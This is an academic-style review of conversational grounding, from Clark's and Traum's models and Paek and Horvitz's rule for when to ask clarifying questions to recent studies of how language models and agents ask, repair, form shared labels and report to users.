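Speakers did not hesitate in the ninth round, as they should have if they always used the most recent or most frequent name. Horton and Gerrig's account is still consistent with this, because the figure and the returning partner together form a more specific reminder than the figure alone. The speaker may have remembered that this partner shared the old perspective, or the partner's presence may just have brought the old name back, and the behaviour would look the same in either case.

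The two explanations predict different behavior when a partner reminds someone of something the partner doesn't know. If Maya has bought Tom a birthday present, seeing him will remind her of it, but she will not start talking about it as though he had heard of it. Horton and Gerrig could say that she also remembers hiding it from him, but that is a memory about what Tom knows, and it plays the same role as common ground in Clark's account. The memory account therefore explains how people find the right name so quickly more convincingly than how they decide whether they are entitled to use it. It also fits Lewis's idea of a basis better than its supporters and critics sometimes suggest. People have to remember the event that gave them something in common before they can draw any conclusions from it, and often remembering it is enough.

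### Live conversation, and more than one partner

Sarah Brown-Schmidt answered the sceptics by studying listeners in live conversation. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences* cites this work as evidence that names are partner-specific in interactive settings, where listeners are less likely to expect a new partner to use a name they settled on with somebody else. The setting matters because a recorded speaker has not agreed on a name with the listener and cannot explain what they meant if the listener is confused, so the listener has less reason to keep track of what the speaker knows. Recordings give experimenters better control over what people hear and when, but they may leave out the conditions in which people use common ground most.

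Brown-Schmidt's work is good evidence against the claim that listeners ignore their partner until the last moment. It is weaker evidence that listeners rely on mutual belief, because a live partner also provides much richer memory cues than a recorded voice. *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences* still describes an active debate over whether inferences about common ground or simpler memory mechanisms best explain how listeners understand agreed names.

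How much people consider their partner also seems to depend on their recent experience. *Interacting With Multiple Partners Improves Communication Skills* (Lev-Ari and Sebanz, 2020) compared participants who described figures to a new partner in every round with participants who kept the same partner throughout. Those with several partners became better communicators, apparently because they became more inclined to take the addressee's perspective. Someone who always talks to the same person can rely on memory and habit, since nearly every name that comes to mind will be one they both know. A speaker who changes partners has to notice that a name used with an earlier partner, such as "the ice skater", means nothing to the new one.

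## Can grounding be written as rules for a machine?

A machine will detect that a new partner doesn't know what "the ice skater" means only if someone has programmed or trained it to. Clark and Schaefer's phases are hard to program because they become clear only afterwards. In *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, Traum (1994) replaced them with grounding acts, which a system can label one utterance at a time. He worked from recorded conversations about moving freight by rail and built the acts into TRAINS, a dialogue system that planned such deliveries with a user.

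### Seven acts and seven states

Traum divides a conversation into discourse units, each of which the two people ground as a whole. The initiator opens the unit and the responder is the other person. They can perform seven acts:

| Grounding act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a unit with something new | "Can you wrap the blue cup" |
| Continue | Adds more to what the same speaker has just said | "and put it in the box by the door?" |
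| Acknowledge | Claims or demonstrates understanding | "Okay" |
| Repair | Corrects the content or adds something missing | "I mean the one on the shelf" |
| Request repair | Asks the other person to repair | "Which one?" |
| Request acknowledgement | Asks the other person to acknowledge | "Did you get that?" |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit | "Never mind" |

Each act leaves the unit in one of seven states:

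| State | What has happened | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| S | Nothing yet | The initiator opens the unit |
| 1 | The initiator has presented something | The responder acknowledges it |
| 2 | The responder has requested a repair | The initiator repairs |
| 3 | The responder has made a repair | The initiator acknowledges it |
| 4 | The initiator has requested a repair | The responder repairs |
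| F | The unit is grounded | Either person opens a new unit |
| D | The unit is dead | Either person opens a new unit |

If Tom had asked Maya which blue cup she meant, their conversation might have gone through the states like this:

| Speaker | Words | Act | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | "Can you wrap the blue cup" | Initiate | 1 |
| Maya | "and put it in the box by the door?" | Continue | 1 |
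| Tom | "The one by the sink?" | Request repair | 2 |
| Maya | "No, the one on the shelf" | Repair | 1 |
| Tom | "Okay" | Acknowledge | F |

After every line, a system following the conversation can determine whether the request is grounded and, if not, what is still missing. The system doesn't have to determine whether Maya has finished. If Tom had said "okay" after her first line, that line would have been grounded as its own unit, and her second line would have opened another.

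The network also rules out some moves. For example, Maya can't acknowledge her own request, so if she adds "okay?" the system should label it a request for acknowledgement. When someone seems to make an impossible move, either the system has mislabelled it or the two people disagree about the current state. Traum treats both as signs that something needs repair.

In Traum's model, acknowledgements don't need to be acknowledged themselves, which avoids the regress he objected to in Clark and Schaefer's model. Either person can still reopen a grounded unit with a repair, and Traum later called state F, the grounded state, a current "best guess" about what the two people share.

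### Where the rules are too simple

Traum first drew a network in which repairs could contain further repairs without limit. He simplified it to seven states because people probably lose track after a couple of levels and start again. The simpler network covers most but not all of the exchanges he found in the recordings.

In one example, a speaker wants to move an engine at Avon and calls it "engine E". The partner says "engine E1", the speaker repeats "E1", and the partner says "okay". The partner's correction puts the unit in state 3 and the speaker's repetition grounds it, so the final "okay" has no further effect. Traum suggests that the partner may have wanted stronger evidence. The model can't represent this because it treats a unit as either grounded or not.

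In another exchange, a speaker says they won't make it in time "if we do that". The partner replies, "well", and asks, "if we do which". The partner has evidently understood the claim but not what "that" refers to. In the model, however, an act applies to a whole unit. Traum considers letting a reply split the unit, with the claim in state F and the referent in state 2. The system would then have to work out how every reply affects every part of what came before.

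The network also doesn't specify when to ask for a repair. Traum handles this separately, by having the system compare the intended meaning with its estimate of what its partner understood. If the partner seems to have understood only part of it, the system continues, and if the partner seems to have understood something else, it repairs. It requests a repair when it finds no plausible interpretation of the partner's words, or can't choose between several. But most utterances could mean something else, so a system that asked every time would be unbearable to use.

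### When a question is worth asking

Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, treat asking as a decision under uncertainty. A system should weigh the trouble of asking now against the likely trouble of going back later. The simplest version of this idea needs only three quantities. Suppose an interpretation is right with probability p, acting on a wrong one costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the system should ask when

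(1 − p)L > c

With L = 10 and c = 1, acting on an interpretation that is 80 percent likely has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. This exceeds c, so the system should ask. At 95 percent, the expected loss is 0.5, so the system should go ahead. Asking and going ahead are equally good at p = 1 − c/L, which here is 0.9.

This also explains why an agent should treat a forecast for Cambridge differently from a train ticket to Cambridge. If a wrong forecast is twice as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask which Cambridge the user means only when it is less than 50 percent sure. If a wrong ticket is a hundred times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 99 percent sure.

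The rule assumes that the answer will establish the correct interpretation, but a system can mishear the answer too. If the question would only raise the probability of a correct interpretation from p to q on average, it is worth (q − p)L. When L = 10, a vague question that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.85 is worth 0.5, so it isn't worth asking at a cost of 1, whereas a question that removed all doubt would be worth 2. Paek and Horvitz's systems choose what to ask about with a more general version of this calculation, called value of information.

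The Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype that handled front-desk requests at Microsoft, demonstrates the approach. A visitor says, "I uh … I need … how do I get to building 25?" The system rates a request for a shuttle as most likely, but not likely enough to act on, with a request for directions close behind. It also calculates that it probably failed to make out the words. It then calculates that the word "directions" would best separate the two possibilities, and says, "I'm sorry, I may not have heard you properly. Did you want directions?"

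The apology is there because the trouble could be at any of four levels. The visitor may not be attending, the system may not have identified the words, it may not have understood the intention behind them, or the two may disagree about what they are doing together. These levels are close to Clark and Schaefer's four states, except that the system assigns a probability to each possible failure. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes how the system chooses among many responses besides asking a question, such as waiting for more information, announcing what it is about to do, or ignoring speech that was probably meant for someone else.

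Questions also become more annoying with repetition, so in the 1999 design the penalty for asking rises rapidly with each question about the same request. If the penalty started at 1 and doubled each time while the expected loss stayed at 2, the first question would be worth asking, the second would break even and the third would do more harm than good.

To estimate such costs, Paek and Horvitz asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who hadn't understood them, and to rate possible replies. People preferred "can you repeat that?" to a request for more information. Paek and Horvitz suggest that a system might therefore sometimes do better to pretend to have misheard. This seems unwise, because someone who thinks the system misheard will probably repeat the same words, which won't help if the system heard them correctly the first time.

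The rule accounts for only the next question, but a conversation can take many turns. In *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, DeVault and Stone discuss systems that choose each utterance for its effect on the whole conversation. These systems use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices made without directly observing the true situation. The model requires a precise account of what each possible utterance could contribute, which DeVault and Stone point out is hard to compute for a system that composes new sentences as it goes.

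The most serious difficulty is that the system has to estimate p itself. When Tom wrapped the wrong cup, he hadn't noticed the one on the shelf, so he would have put p close to 1 and, under the rule, gone ahead. Paek and Horvitz deal with part of this by keeping a record of the dialogue. If the user keeps correcting the system's guesses, the system becomes less likely to act on a guess in similar circumstances. That helps with repeated mistakes, but not with the first one or any that the user doesn't notice.

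### Why acknowledgements cannot produce certainty

Acknowledgements make understanding more likely, but the coordinated attack problem shows that no number of them can make it certain if messages may get lost. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends word to attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that he knows it. If the second general's acknowledgement arrives, the first knows this, but the second doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge but not the next. Common knowledge, the counterpart of mutual belief for things people know, requires every level.

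Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed this problem in the 1990 work that contains the proof Traum cites. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he will attack either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the sender would attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the exchange wasn't the shortest. A joint attack can be guaranteed only if the generals would attack without exchanging any messages. This holds even if every messenger gets through.

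The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that coordination can fail even when people, unlike the generals, don't need a guarantee and would act if they were likely enough to succeed. In a version of his email game, a ferry to an island runs on fewer than half of all days, and only Maya can find out whether it is running. She and Tom would like to meet on the island, but each would lose more by going alone than they would gain by meeting. On days when the ferry runs, Maya's computer automatically emails Tom's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Maya and Tom can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

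If Tom receives nothing, the ferry probably isn't running, so he stays at home. Now suppose Maya knows that it is running but has had no confirmation. Either her message got lost or Tom's confirmation did. If each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, the probability that hers did is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

Tom has probably heard nothing and will stay at home, so Maya should stay at home too. If Tom has confirmed once and heard nothing back, he can calculate in the same way that his confirmation probably got lost, in which case Maya is staying at home. The same reasoning applies however many messages they have sent, so two perfectly rational players never meet, even if their computers have exchanged twenty confirmations.

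Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion avoids the generals' problem because it requires only enough understanding for current purposes. Under the rule for asking, people can go ahead once p reaches 1 − c/L. In *Grounding Criterion* (2000), Horvitz and Paek tried to define this level of understanding formally.

Accepting some risk does not by itself solve the email game, because Maya and Tom were already willing to take a risk. They expect a confirmation of every confirmation, so each silence makes them doubt that the other will go. Suppose instead that they agree to stop after Tom's first confirmation, and that 1 percent of messages get lost. Once Tom has confirmed, he can be 99 percent sure that Maya knows he is coming. On days when the ferry runs, they both go 98 percent of the time, neither goes 1 percent of the time, and Tom goes alone slightly less than 1 percent of the time. This is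 a good arrangement for him unless he would lose at least 99 times as much by going alone as he would gain by meeting her.

Ordinary conversation is more like this second arrangement, since people soon stop acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. When Tom says "okay" and Maya goes back to packing, he has no reason to think she didn't hear him.

Another assumption in both puzzles is that anyone who receives a message understands it. The giver and follower on the Map Task heard each other clearly when they said "a vast meadow", but they meant different meadows, and repeating the phrase would not have revealed this.

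### Learning when to ask from transcripts

Paek and Horvitz initially built their networks by hand, and for the Receptionist they drew on interviews with real receptionists and videotapes of them at work. A designer could try to avoid this work by using supervised learning to train a model on recorded conversations to predict what the person did next. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that this may never work properly for grounding. In their example, Bob asks Alice what she is looking at, and she says that magpies are building a nest outside. He asks, "Building what?", but he could also reasonably have replied "Awesome!" or "I saw that". A transcript records only the reply he gave.

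A transcript also leaves out how sure Bob was of what he had heard. Two people who differ only in p should make different decisions, and a model given only the words can't infer why one asked and the other didn't. It is in the same position as the overhearers who listened to the tangram conversations but could not ask about them.

Madureira and Schlangen tested how well human overhearers can do the model's task of deciding when to ask for clarification. They used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and the other rebuilds it from clip art. Requests for clarification make up about 11 percent of the second player's utterances. Three people read the dialogue up to each of 90 points, saw the scene so far and decided whether to ask something. The original player had asked for clarification at half of these points.

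One of the three judges asked a question at 36 percent of the points, and another did at 85 percent. Agreement among the three, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When Madureira and Schlangen counted the original player as a fourth judge, alpha fell to 0.02.

They also scored the overhearers by F1, which combines the share of a person's questions that match the original player's with the share of the original player's questions that the person finds. The overhearers averaged 0.51, not much above the best models' 0.41. However, someone who asked at every point would have scored 0.67, because the original player had asked at half of them. The models were presumably tested on ordinary games, where questions are much rarer and a high score is harder to get, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the overhearers'.

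This pilot study included only three people, so it can't establish how much players would differ during a real game. But it suggests that the transcript is a poor answer key. Madureira and Schlangen suggest showing people several possible questions and asking which would be acceptable at a given point. They also consider reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model could then find out whether a question helped, but it would need a realistic partner to practise with.

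### Labelling what people did

People agree much more about what an utterance did than about whether they would have asked a question. For *Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), two annotators labeled about 10,000 utterances with Traum's acts. Half came from Meetup, a typed game in which two players move through a building and try to end up in the same room. The other half came from Spot the Difference, in which two people compare slightly different pictures over an audio call. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for Meetup and 0.78 for Spot the Difference. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

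Mohapatra and colleagues split Traum's act of acknowledging into four, which lets them record how well a unit is grounded. They normally rate grounding as high if the listener repeats the information, medium if the listener says "okay" or uses the information in a reply, and low if the listener just moves on.

| Act | Meetup (typed) | Spot the Difference (spoken) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | 2,633 | 3,723 |
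| Acknowledge by using the information | 1,273 | 542 |
| Acknowledge by moving on | 937 | 117 |
| Acknowledge explicitly | 364 | 1,233 |
| Acknowledge by repeating | 10 | 153 |
| Repair | 86 | 977 |
| Request repair | 42 | 339 |
| Request acknowledgement | 1 | 3 |
| Cancel | 4 | 2 |

The speakers said "okay" and made repairs far more often than the typists did. Clark and Brennan's account predicts this, since an extra turn takes more effort at a keyboard, but the two games also differ in other ways.

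The annotations also test Traum's claim that a system can label each utterance as it comes. In Spot the Difference, the annotators needed later utterances to correctly label 171 of the 4,934 utterances (about 3.5 percent). In Meetup, they went back and changed 23 of 5,131 labels. The claim therefore holds for nearly all utterances, at least when trained people label them using a detailed manual.

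A few exchanges did not fit the network's rules. In one, a player asks whether there is a bed and is told yes. The player later asks, "Was there a bed again?", then adds, "ah yes, never mind". In Traum's model, a unit is abandoned when its initiator cancels, so the bed would no longer be grounded. The annotators sensibly decided that the player had cancelled only the second question and that both players still knew about the bed.

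Mohapatra and colleagues then trained T5, a language model released several years earlier, to assign the labels. On Meetup it identified 99 percent of the initiating utterances but none of the requests for repair, requests for acknowledgement or cancellations. They suggest these acts were too rare for it to learn, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because T5 also missed every repair in Spot the Difference, where there were 977. When they gave rare acts more weight, it found 57 percent of the repairs in Meetup, which had only 86, and still none in Spot the Difference.

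T5 is a weak model by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what newer models can recognise. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (2026), an ESSLLI summer-school course taught mainly to doctoral students, still covers grounding acts and now includes using large language models to label them.

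## Do language models establish common ground with the people they talk to?

Labels like Traum's let researchers compare a model with a person at the same point in the same conversation. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They showed GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, each conversation up to a point where the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both the model's messages and the original ones.

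They counted three grounding acts. A clarification request asks what the other person meant, and a follow-up question asks for more about something the listener has understood. They counted an acknowledgement only if the whole message did nothing but signal understanding, as "I see" does. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain these acts than people's were, but the gap varied a good deal:

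| Conversation | Follow-up questions (GPT-3.5 / people) | Acknowledgements (GPT-3.5 / people) | Clarification requests (GPT-3.5 / people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8% / 27.9% | 1.1% / 12.9% | 0% / 3.1% |
| English lessons | 11.6% / 12.0% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 0.6% / 3.8% |
| Persuasion | 1.7% / 8.2% | 1.8% / 6.1% | 0% / 0.3% |

In one lesson, a student said that being the leader of the class was like being the president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student and said that leading a class is a big responsibility. That reply would suit almost any class leader, so it gives the student very little evidence of how the model interpreted the words.

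The shortfall in acknowledgements is partly due to how they were defined. One of GPT-3.5's replies to a person seeking support began "I can understand why that would make you feel down" but then gave advice, so it did not count as an acknowledgement. The length of the replies doesn't explain the shortage of questions as easily.

### What preference training did

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that part of the cause was preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers judges preferred. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on examples of following instructions and then on preferences. The first stage did not change how well the model's grounding acts matched people's, but during the second stage the match got worse for all three acts.

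Preference training had a less consistent effect on how often models used grounding acts. Mistral's follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages, but its acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 percent. In a separate set of Llama models, grounding acts became 7 or 12 percent less frequent on average, depending on the training method.

They also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose to 42.3 percent of its messages, more than the 27.9 percent for people. The timing of these questions improved somewhat, with the model's agreement with people on when to ask them rising from 0.12 to 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.36 between two people. Its few clarification requests still came at the right moments no more often than chance.

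### Users do most of the repair

The people in those conversations never saw the model's messages, so they could not object to them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

| Share of that speaker's turns | With a chatbot | With a person as assistant |
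|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Users of the chatbots clarified three times as often as the chatbots did and asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions. This comparison, the study's best-known result, is between people in one role and models in another. People who played assistants clarified in 2 percent of their turns, as the chatbots did. The main difference in the chatbot logs is how much correcting the users had to do. Some of that difference may come from the requests, since MultiWOZ users were mostly arranging things like hotels and trains, where it is fairly obvious what an assistant needs to know.

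Among people who used ChatGPT more than once, 10.7 percent of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request they had made in the previous half hour.

Earlier misunderstandings predicted later ones. In the ChatGPT logs, the probability that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the previous turn had also dealt with one. In the Bing logs, the corresponding probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe the failures as compounding, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were harder than others, or some users more exacting. These figures don't separate the two explanations.

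They then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later correct, clarify, follow up or do none of these, and kept the requests it was most confident about. A tested model gets a point if its response matches the one the prediction calls for, which may be a clarifying question, a follow-up question or just an answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from random choice. The models were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and 2 percent of the time when one was.

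Only about a quarter of the requests call for a plain answer, so a model that never asked anything would score roughly 23 percent. The result shows that these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, hardly ever opened with a question. It is weaker evidence that they should have, because the requests that supposedly need clarification include "What causes tailbone pain?", and a short list of common causes seems a good reply to that. Others, such as a block of code with no instructions, clearly do need a question.

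### A puzzle that needs two

The number of questions asked doesn't show whether two partners understand each other well enough to complete a task. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley's *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore uses a task much like Clark and Krych's Lego building. A Helper sees a pattern of four tiles and tells a Worker how to make it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, which was the Helper for half of them and the Worker for the other half. The same tiles recurred in new arrangements, so a pair could save effort by agreeing on names for them. Half the Helpers could see the Worker's board.

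Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. When Clark and Krych hid the blocks, their pairs talked about twice as much and still made few mistakes. The pairs with GPT-4.1 didn't talk more when the board was hidden, and they clarified and repaired less. They also didn't improve from one puzzle to the next, whether or not the Helper could see the board.

The transcripts suggest why. In one, GPT-4.1 told a participant where to put a beige tile, and the participant asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress, then went straight on to the next tile instead of asking what the board looked like. In other cases, a participant corrected the model, but it kept using its original assumption.

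The pairs did settle on one kind of shorthand, but it was the people who adapted. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it used identification numbers for the tiles, and some participants picked these up ("put ID0 on 0,0"). The model still gave full descriptions alongside the numbers, so its partner had no less to read. People shortened their descriptions to phrases like "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

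Poelitz and colleagues did not test pairs of people on the same puzzles, so the comparison with human partners relies on earlier experiments. They had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so they could also have missed a modest improvement. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and they expect later models to behave differently.

### Whether people bother to repair

People may also make less effort in conversation when their partner is a machine. In a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, described by Poelitz and colleagues, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were dealing with an AI rather than a person. A more humanlike design made them more willing to repair it.

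Corti and Gillespie's result may still be compatible with the chatbot logs, where users corrected misunderstandings in 18 percent of their turns. The result concerns how readily people repair a misunderstanding when one occurs, whereas the logs show how often they make repairs overall. If chatbots misunderstand a great deal, users could let many mistakes go and still make more corrections than they would with a person. The 18 percent figure would then understate how often chatbots misunderstand users.

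Experience can have the same effect as belief. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), people matched pictures of baskets using descriptions from GPT-5.2. Some asked clarifying questions at first but stopped when they got no useful answers. Stopping is reasonable when a partner doesn't answer, but it also removes the model's best evidence that its descriptions are unclear.

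### Reports in the agent's own vocabulary

By 2026, people were giving agents long tasks and reading only their replies. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the requester could understand those replies. It collected 480 replies from eight models, each working on four research and business projects for a scripted requester. A reply failed if the requester couldn't interpret it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request.

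In October 2026 they reported that 54 percent had failed. The failure rate ranged from 30 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5. In one report on answering questions about long documents, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a result matched "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was the number a search tool had assigned to a paper, and the requester had never seen it.

Of the failed replies, 46 percent referred to material like this and 42 percent used a label the agent had made up while working. Replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use failed 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those that followed none. However, none of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained a made-up label, so agents can avoid using such labels even after long work.

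Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies by listing the questions a requester would need answered and looking for the answers in everything the requester had seen. Its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 82 percent of the time, about as well as the individual annotators matched one another. Unlike the scripted requester, a real user could ask what R07 is, so after many of these failures they would need another exchange but wouldn't lose the whole result.

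Jiang and colleagues also had the models write 256 of the replies again under different instructions. Reminding the model that the user had seen only their own messages and its earlier replies lowered the failure rate only from 52 to 50 percent. Adding a list of what the reply must contain, including a definition of every name the user hadn't seen, cut it to 43 percent. When a second model revised the original replies to follow the same list, the rate fell to 36 percent. The models could evidently explain their terms, but a reminder of what the user had seen was not enough to make them do it.

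### Do models learn to say less?

Two people who keep referring to the same things shorten their descriptions, as the tangram pairs did when they arrived at "the ice skater". *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models on a similar game with four pictures and six rounds. Without special instructions, none became more efficient, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. When told to keep shortening their messages, these three did, but they kept changing the words, so the listener had to work out each description again. They behaved like people only when also told to reuse their earlier words. GPT-4 was much better as a listener. When it read descriptions that people had shortened, its accuracy improved almost as people's does.

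Newer models do better at the game but still don't shorten their descriptions without being prompted. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other five times, taking turns as director. They ran GPT-5 in October 2025 and didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Correct choices, first round | Correct choices, later | Words per description |
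|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last round |

The two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than the people, and they reused more of their earlier words. They had apparently established some common ground, since they were right only 56 percent of the time at the start. They were not brief, but speaking takes people time and effort, and as Jones and colleagues point out, a model has no comparable reason to economise. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) supports this explanation, because short shared names did emerge when training rewarded brevity as well as success.

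In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on resemblance, such as "leaping dancer". Its messages to people were then as short as people's own, and 59 percent of its partners thought it was human. These mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 still chose correctly less often than pairs of people, so message length was not their main problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models differ in what they see in the figures. Without those instructions, GPT-5 mostly described the figures' geometry, while people mostly said what the figures looked like.

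Zeng, Li and colleagues got a worse result from GPT-5.2 with the baskets. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 80 percent to over 90 for pairs of people, but fell from 92 to 77 for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 percent and dropped by about 15 points a round, partly because the model began describing baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep replies quick. In a few extra runs between two copies of the model with reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was 92 or 100 percent, so the decline may reflect that setting more than the model's ability to establish common ground.

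To reconcile the two studies, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, ran pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 through five rounds of the basket task, this time leaving the pictures from earlier rounds in view. All the pairs were accurate. Told to be concise but informative, the models stayed wordy, with GPT-5.2 using 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 using 710. Forceful instructions to use very few words cut these counts by 63 and 76 percent, respectively. GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "bunny red eye" and still got 97.5 percent right in the last round. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole reduction. The result still resembles Jiang and colleagues' finding about reports, where models also followed a specific instruction but made little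 use of a general reason for doing the same thing.

A shared label is a conceptual pact only if it is specific to a particular pair of speakers. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by pairing one speaker's turns with turns about the same tangram from a different conversation. Real human pairs shared wording far more often than these artificial pairs, so their labels depended on a common history. For GPT-5, 97.9 percent of turns contained shared wording in the real pairs and 98.2 percent in the artificial ones.

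This suggests that two copies of GPT-5 use the same words because they are the same model. However, GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and turns that long will nearly always have some phrase in common. With both figures so close to 100 percent, the measure could hardly have detected a pact even if there was one. The lack of shortening is better evidence. By late in the game, people used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 used about 90 percent as many.

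### When a guess is better than a question

Shaikh and colleagues attribute the missing questions to training. Judges who compare single replies tend to prefer the one that answers immediately. In one widely used preference dataset, 13.8 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. In the emotional support conversations, a version of GPT-3.5 trained in an older style asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, while the chat version asked fewer than half as many.

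But the judges may have had good reason, because answering a question also takes effort. Paek and Horvitz's rule weighs that effort against the expected loss from a mistake, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise values a question by its expected effect on what the user finally gets. If the user can correct a wrong guess in one message, a mistake takes no more effort to fix than a question takes to answer, and the model should guess.

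Guessing looks worse when the user's effort is counted, because the user has to read the wrong answer, notice that it is wrong and correct it successfully. Corrections often seem to fail, since about 30 percent of those in the chatbot logs led to another. The effort is small for a quick reply about tailbone pain but can be large for a long piece of research.

If models made this trade-off, they should ask more questions before long tasks. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested three research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4. They reported that the agents often failed to notice that a request lacked important information, and often went ahead without asking even when they did notice. The agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training, and their searches drew less on the user's own words.

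Wen and colleagues found that removing a single kind of detail from a request, such as the period or place the user cared about, made the agent's reports significantly worse at meeting the original need. The citations stayed about as accurate, so a user who checked the sources would find nothing wrong. Each report was scored against the full request, which the agent hadn't seen, so some loss was inevitable. The results measure how much the missing details mattered. Asking the user a question would recover those details only if the agent asked the right one and the user could answer it.

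Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Efficiency can explain much of how chatbots handle quick requests, but not why some research agents notice missing information and carry on without asking. Training seems the better explanation for the agents' behavior, since a habit of not asking that suits short answers would carry over to long tasks.

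Users can't always include all the necessary details in their first request. Wen and colleagues based their incomplete requests on the logs of three junior researchers, who had rewritten their queries after reading a first report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. Some of the researchers may have worked out what they wanted only after reading a report that didn't provide it. For such users, an agent might do better to state its interpretation, or send a short draft, before starting the full report.

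## Does conversation help AI agents combine what each of them knows?

Two AI agents working on the same task often have private information, meaning relevant facts that only one of them has. For example, two coding agents may each have read half of a program's files because the whole program is too long for either. They have to communicate to use all the information. Researchers test how well agents do this by taking a problem that one model can solve alone, splitting it between two agents, and comparing the pair's results with the single model's.

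In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents mazes drawn as six-by-six grids of symbols. Each agent's copy had about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked.

Davidson and colleagues tested each of 32 models on mazes in three conditions: alone with the complete map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself, each holding one half-map. The second condition separates the difficulty of merging two maps from the difficulty of talking about them. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a complete one, and nearly all did worse in pairs.

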